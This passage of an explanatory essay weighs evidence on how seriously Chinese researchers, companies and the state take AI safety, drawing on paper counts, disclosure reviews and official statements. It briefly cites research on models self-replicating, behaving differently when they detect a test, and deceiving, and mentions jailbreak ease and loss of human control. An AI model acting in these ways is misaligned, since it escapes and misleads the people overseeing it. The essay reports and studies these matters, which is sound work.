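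Counting only English-language papers may or may not exaggerate growth. If Chinese researchers moved from Chinese journals to English-language preprints during these years, the count would treat a change of language as new output. If Chinese-language safety work grew just as fast or faster, the total would be too low, but the trend would not be exaggerated. The same uncertainty applies to Concordia AI's series to the extent that it relies on English-language papers. The twelve papers in Concordia AI's spring 2026 newsletter all have English titles.

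## What the papers show about whether China takes AI safety seriously

Concordia AI's count comes up most often in arguments about American policy, and people draw conclusions of quite different strength from it.

In the May 2024 podcast *The State of AI Safety in China*, Kwan Yee Ng asked how much China cares about the risks of frontier AI and whether it will take meaningful action against them. In its introduction to the episode, the Carnegie Council credits both the Chinese government and the Chinese AI community with working on the risks, and concludes that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". The papers support the claim about the AI community, but they are much weaker evidence about the government.

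Brian Tse used the data more narrowly in *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. While describing where China's AI companies are, he mentioned around 31 groups that had each published a few safety papers, and named the five cities with the most: Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. The host, Nathan Labenz, drew the political conclusion, arguing that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who uses claims about China to justify "apparently reckless plans" of their own. This inference is modest because it doesn't require China to be willing to slow down. Labenz added that the evidence did not rule out a hidden agenda.

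Labenz relied more heavily on the count in his 2026 episode on the "but China" objection. According to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026, a more than tenfold increase. Concordia AI's own averages for 2023 are six or seven a month, so the rise is closer to eight- or ninefold. Labenz also estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. This range is very wide, and at its lower end China would match all of those countries combined. But his general point, that the two sides are not orders of magnitude apart, fits ETO's broader count, in which the American total is less than twice the Chinese one.

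In one forum debate about the relative merits of American and Chinese AI, a participant doubted that China had much of a safety community and asked where its counterparts to American evaluation groups were. Another replied with the summary of the 2024 edition of Concordia AI's report, including its figure of nearly 15 papers a month, and concluded only that a Chinese safety discussion existed and was much less prominent than the American one. The sceptic agreed, but thought the work mostly followed Western ideas and came from academics and local governments rather than the heads of leading laboratories.

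The research doesn't show whether China would slow down AI development, which is a step in the policy argument. Thompson (2026) sets out that argument in *How China Thinks About AI*: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, it can't slow down unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. A country could produce hundreds of papers on loss of control and still refuse to slow down. Thorbecke (2026) overlooks this in *The AI arms race has a new front*, which describes Chinese research as "punching holes" in the "but-China" argument. The example is a study by a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University, which tested five leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and found that the basic building blocks of loss of control were already present and measurable. The study is good evidence that Chinese scientists work on the problem,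 but it doesn't show what Chinese companies would do if American ones paused.

### Researchers

The papers show that Chinese scientists do work on the safety of advanced AI. Even if a strict reader threw out half of the papers from April 2026 as irrelevant or poor, 28 would remain.

Some of this research covers subjects central to concerns about loss of control, though some deals with tamer ones, such as factual errors or politically awkward answers. Labenz went through a number of the papers and matched them with Western work on the same problems. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) corresponds to research on self-replication by the American group Palisade Research. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) deals with models that behave differently when they detect a test, which Anthropic has also studied. *DeceptionBench* (2025) is close to work on deception by Apollo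 Research, a British evaluation group.

The resemblance also supports the forum sceptic's view that Chinese researchers follow a Western agenda. At the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in July 2026, speakers presented research that credited Apollo, Palisade and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, as inspiration. This influence is relevant to whether China will originate new safety techniques, but it doesn't count against the claim that Chinese scientists study the same dangers, since scientists everywhere build on earlier work.

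Researchers can also publish on a risk without fearing it. A professor with many safety publications told Labenz that colleagues did not compare estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and did not read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI, because it was "too political". A researcher may study deception in language models because the problem is interesting or because conferences accept papers on it. The number of papers therefore does not show whether Bill Drexel is right in his milder claim that people in China voice concern about advanced AI less often than people in the West.

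Public statements are better evidence on that point. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* profiles three of the most vocal scientists: Huang Tiejun, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Zhou Bowen, head of Shanghai AI Lab; and Zhang Bo, a professor at Tsinghua. The newsletter calls the assumption that China has no conversation about AI risk "quite silly". Two of the three run state-backed laboratories, so concern about the risks extends beyond junior academics.

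### Companies

The companies' record is much weaker. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun up to 15 September 2026. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of them, and another 13 had some disclosure but no result that matched the model. The other 31 had a published safety result, but only nine of those (1.1% of all the models) had one at or before launch, as China Economic Review reported.

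Companies may also test in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does for frontier risks, according to Lee. The total of 857 models averages about 95 per company, so it presumably includes many minor variants that few developers anywhere would document separately. Concordia AI's finding avoids this problem by counting companies instead of models. Even by that more lenient measure, only five of ten leading developers published any safety result in the past year.

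Tests by outsiders also support this conclusion. Labenz opened his 2026 episode by conceding that Chinese models and services have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference, and that the American and Chinese fields would look much more alike without them. But a smaller gap would remain, according to findings from one of the two sources he cited, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI. Gleave found that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier to jailbreak than the OpenAI and Anthropic models, and that Chinese models were easier still.

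Part of the gap arises because Chinese rules apply to the service a company offers the public, which can include a separate monitor that cuts users off. A test of the bare model misses that monitor. This is a fair defence of a chatbot used inside China, but a weak one when someone abroad downloads the model and runs it without the monitor. Labenz considers this a real blind spot in Chinese thinking. The Chinese authorities may be able to force a dangerous model off domestic servers, but no other government has the same power.

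Chinese companies have also failed to keep some of their safety promises. At a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, developers from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing a framework for managing severe risks. Zhipu (Z.ai) was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and Labenz still listed the missing frameworks as a failure in 2026. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made a similar domestic pledge in December 2024, but DeepSeek was absent when the companies renewed it the following summer. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies see standard-setting as the government's job and would think it presumptuous to publish their own.

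Compliance is patchy outside China too. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies, describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Critics can still hold a company to what a weak framework says. The institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) placed no Chinese company in the top group of three, though reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, and Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risks.

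The evidence changed somewhat in the autumn of 2026, mostly after SemiAnalysis finished its review. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to Thorbecke. Such a safeguard has a commercial downside, since customers who want help with legitimate security work also get a weaker tool.

Thorbecke lists several other steps. Tencent published an 81-page system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for its Hy4 model and included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and did not release the weights of the more powerful version, though companies can also withhold weights for commercial reasons. These steps show that the SemiAnalysis figure is going out of date, but they cover only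 a few releases over a few weeks, so it is too early to call them standard practice.

### The state

Chinese leaders talk about loss of control more openly than most American politicians do. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that the more AI advances, "the more rapidly safeguards against loss of control must improve". He also called for monitoring, early-warning and emergency-response systems. Beijing's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September, explicitly includes loss-of-control risks. In November, the official Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen included a call to keep AI "always under human control".

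The strongest language came the same month from an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. It warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose aims conflict with what people want, and that such AI might endanger humanity. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the starkest warning about existential risk from a publication of such authority. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

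Officials do not appear to rank this risk first. Lee describes a signed essay from September 2026 in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sorts AI risks into six categories. He begins with political security, warning that hostile forces could use fake audio, video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposes stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slower AI development. Lee concludes that Chinese officials mainly weigh speed against control, while Americans weigh it against safety.

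The government is also pushing to get AI adopted as fast as possible. Its "AI+" initiative aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The foreign ministry's dismissal of calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" fits that programme, as well as a belief that the state can contain whatever goes wrong. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. If the government trusts that this would work, it has less reason to slow development in advance.

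The binding rules reflect these priorities. According to Lawfare, a company registering a public chatbot must document where its training data came from, pass content-safety tests covering 31 listed risks in five categories, and file a plan for handling forbidden output. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a newer state-led effort to build a safety benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations, among other concerns. The binding rules protect users, but a company could satisfy them without testing whether its model resists shutdown.

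One episode in 2023 counts against the claim that Beijing would never slow AI down. For roughly six months, Labenz says, Chinese companies that had ChatGPT-like models could not launch them while regulators wrote the standards. So the government held back its own industry, at some commercial cost, in the middle of a race. But it delayed only public launches, not the training of stronger models, and the resulting rules dealt mainly with content. The episode shows that the state can and will impose a pause for its own reasons, but not whether it would do so over loss of control while American companies carried on.

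Concordia AI's count adds little evidence on whether China takes AI safety seriously. Shanghai AI Lab is state-backed and contributed to about a tenth of the papers, so public money pays for some of the research, and the authorities allow researchers to publish openly on subjects such as deception and self-replication. A government hostile to the whole subject would probably not fund this work or allow its publication. The papers don't show how much weight officials give to the results.

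### From papers to practice

Most of the groups on Concordia AI's list are at universities, where researchers have no power to delay a product launch. Academics can also advance their careers by publishing, whether or not a company uses their work. Companies have their own laboratories, but Lee notes that Chinese developers' most immediate worry is usually breaking the rules, especially on politically sensitive content, because that can jeopardise their business. Safety staff who spend their time on banned topics have less time for catastrophic risks.

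Competition has the same effect. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would still advance, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He worried more about jobs and American companies controlling the technology than about loss of control, but his reasoning applies to that risk too. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that AI systems capable of improving themselves will require international cooperation on safety, yet the company wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

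In the United States, some of the pressure on companies comes from independent non-profits. Labenz found no comparable sector in China, where people who do this kind of work have institutional jobs and careers. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026, Nick Corvino attributed this mainly to money. EconoTimes reported his argument that limited philanthropy and a lack of established full-time posts leave independent safety researchers with "basically no money". Commercial safety providers can survive only if customers are willing to pay. The funding structure and the rules for non-profits therefore favour work inside established institutions.

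Chinese law makes it difficult for foreign donors to fill the gap. A foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimate that Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the figure does not show how much went to AI safety. Corvino's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody has quantified it.

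Universities have kept publishing despite a shortage of independent funding, and the number of papers has risen ninefold. The shortage is more likely to hurt work that universities have little reason to do, such as publicly grading companies, following up on broken promises or spending years on an unfashionable idea. Such work connects research to what companies do, so the number of papers could keep growing while that connection stays weak.

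Safety research trains people and produces methods, and companies and regulators can draw on both when they decide to act. For example, a regulator that wants to test AI models for deception needs people who know how. Chinese researchers also have close ties to officials. Tse told Labenz that the technology and policy worlds are closely intertwined in Chinese cities. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international discussions on AI safety, brings together Zhou Bowen, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. But AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own and was not yet set up to do significant research or testing itself.

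Expertise has moved towards practice in some documented cases. For example, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI produced a risk management framework, and Shanghai AI Lab used software from the British government's AI safety institute for the accompanying model tests. Tse has said that Concordia AI also helps leading companies write safety frameworks and takes part in national standards committees. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety and security assessments. The Chinese term covers both safety and security, so the invitation does not by itself show that the tests deal with frontier risks.

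The clearest case is DeepSeek, which paid Concordia AI to look for the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. Ten years ago there would have been hardly anyone in China to hire for this work. DeepSeek now has a detailed account of its model's failures, but it isn't yet clear what the company has done about them.
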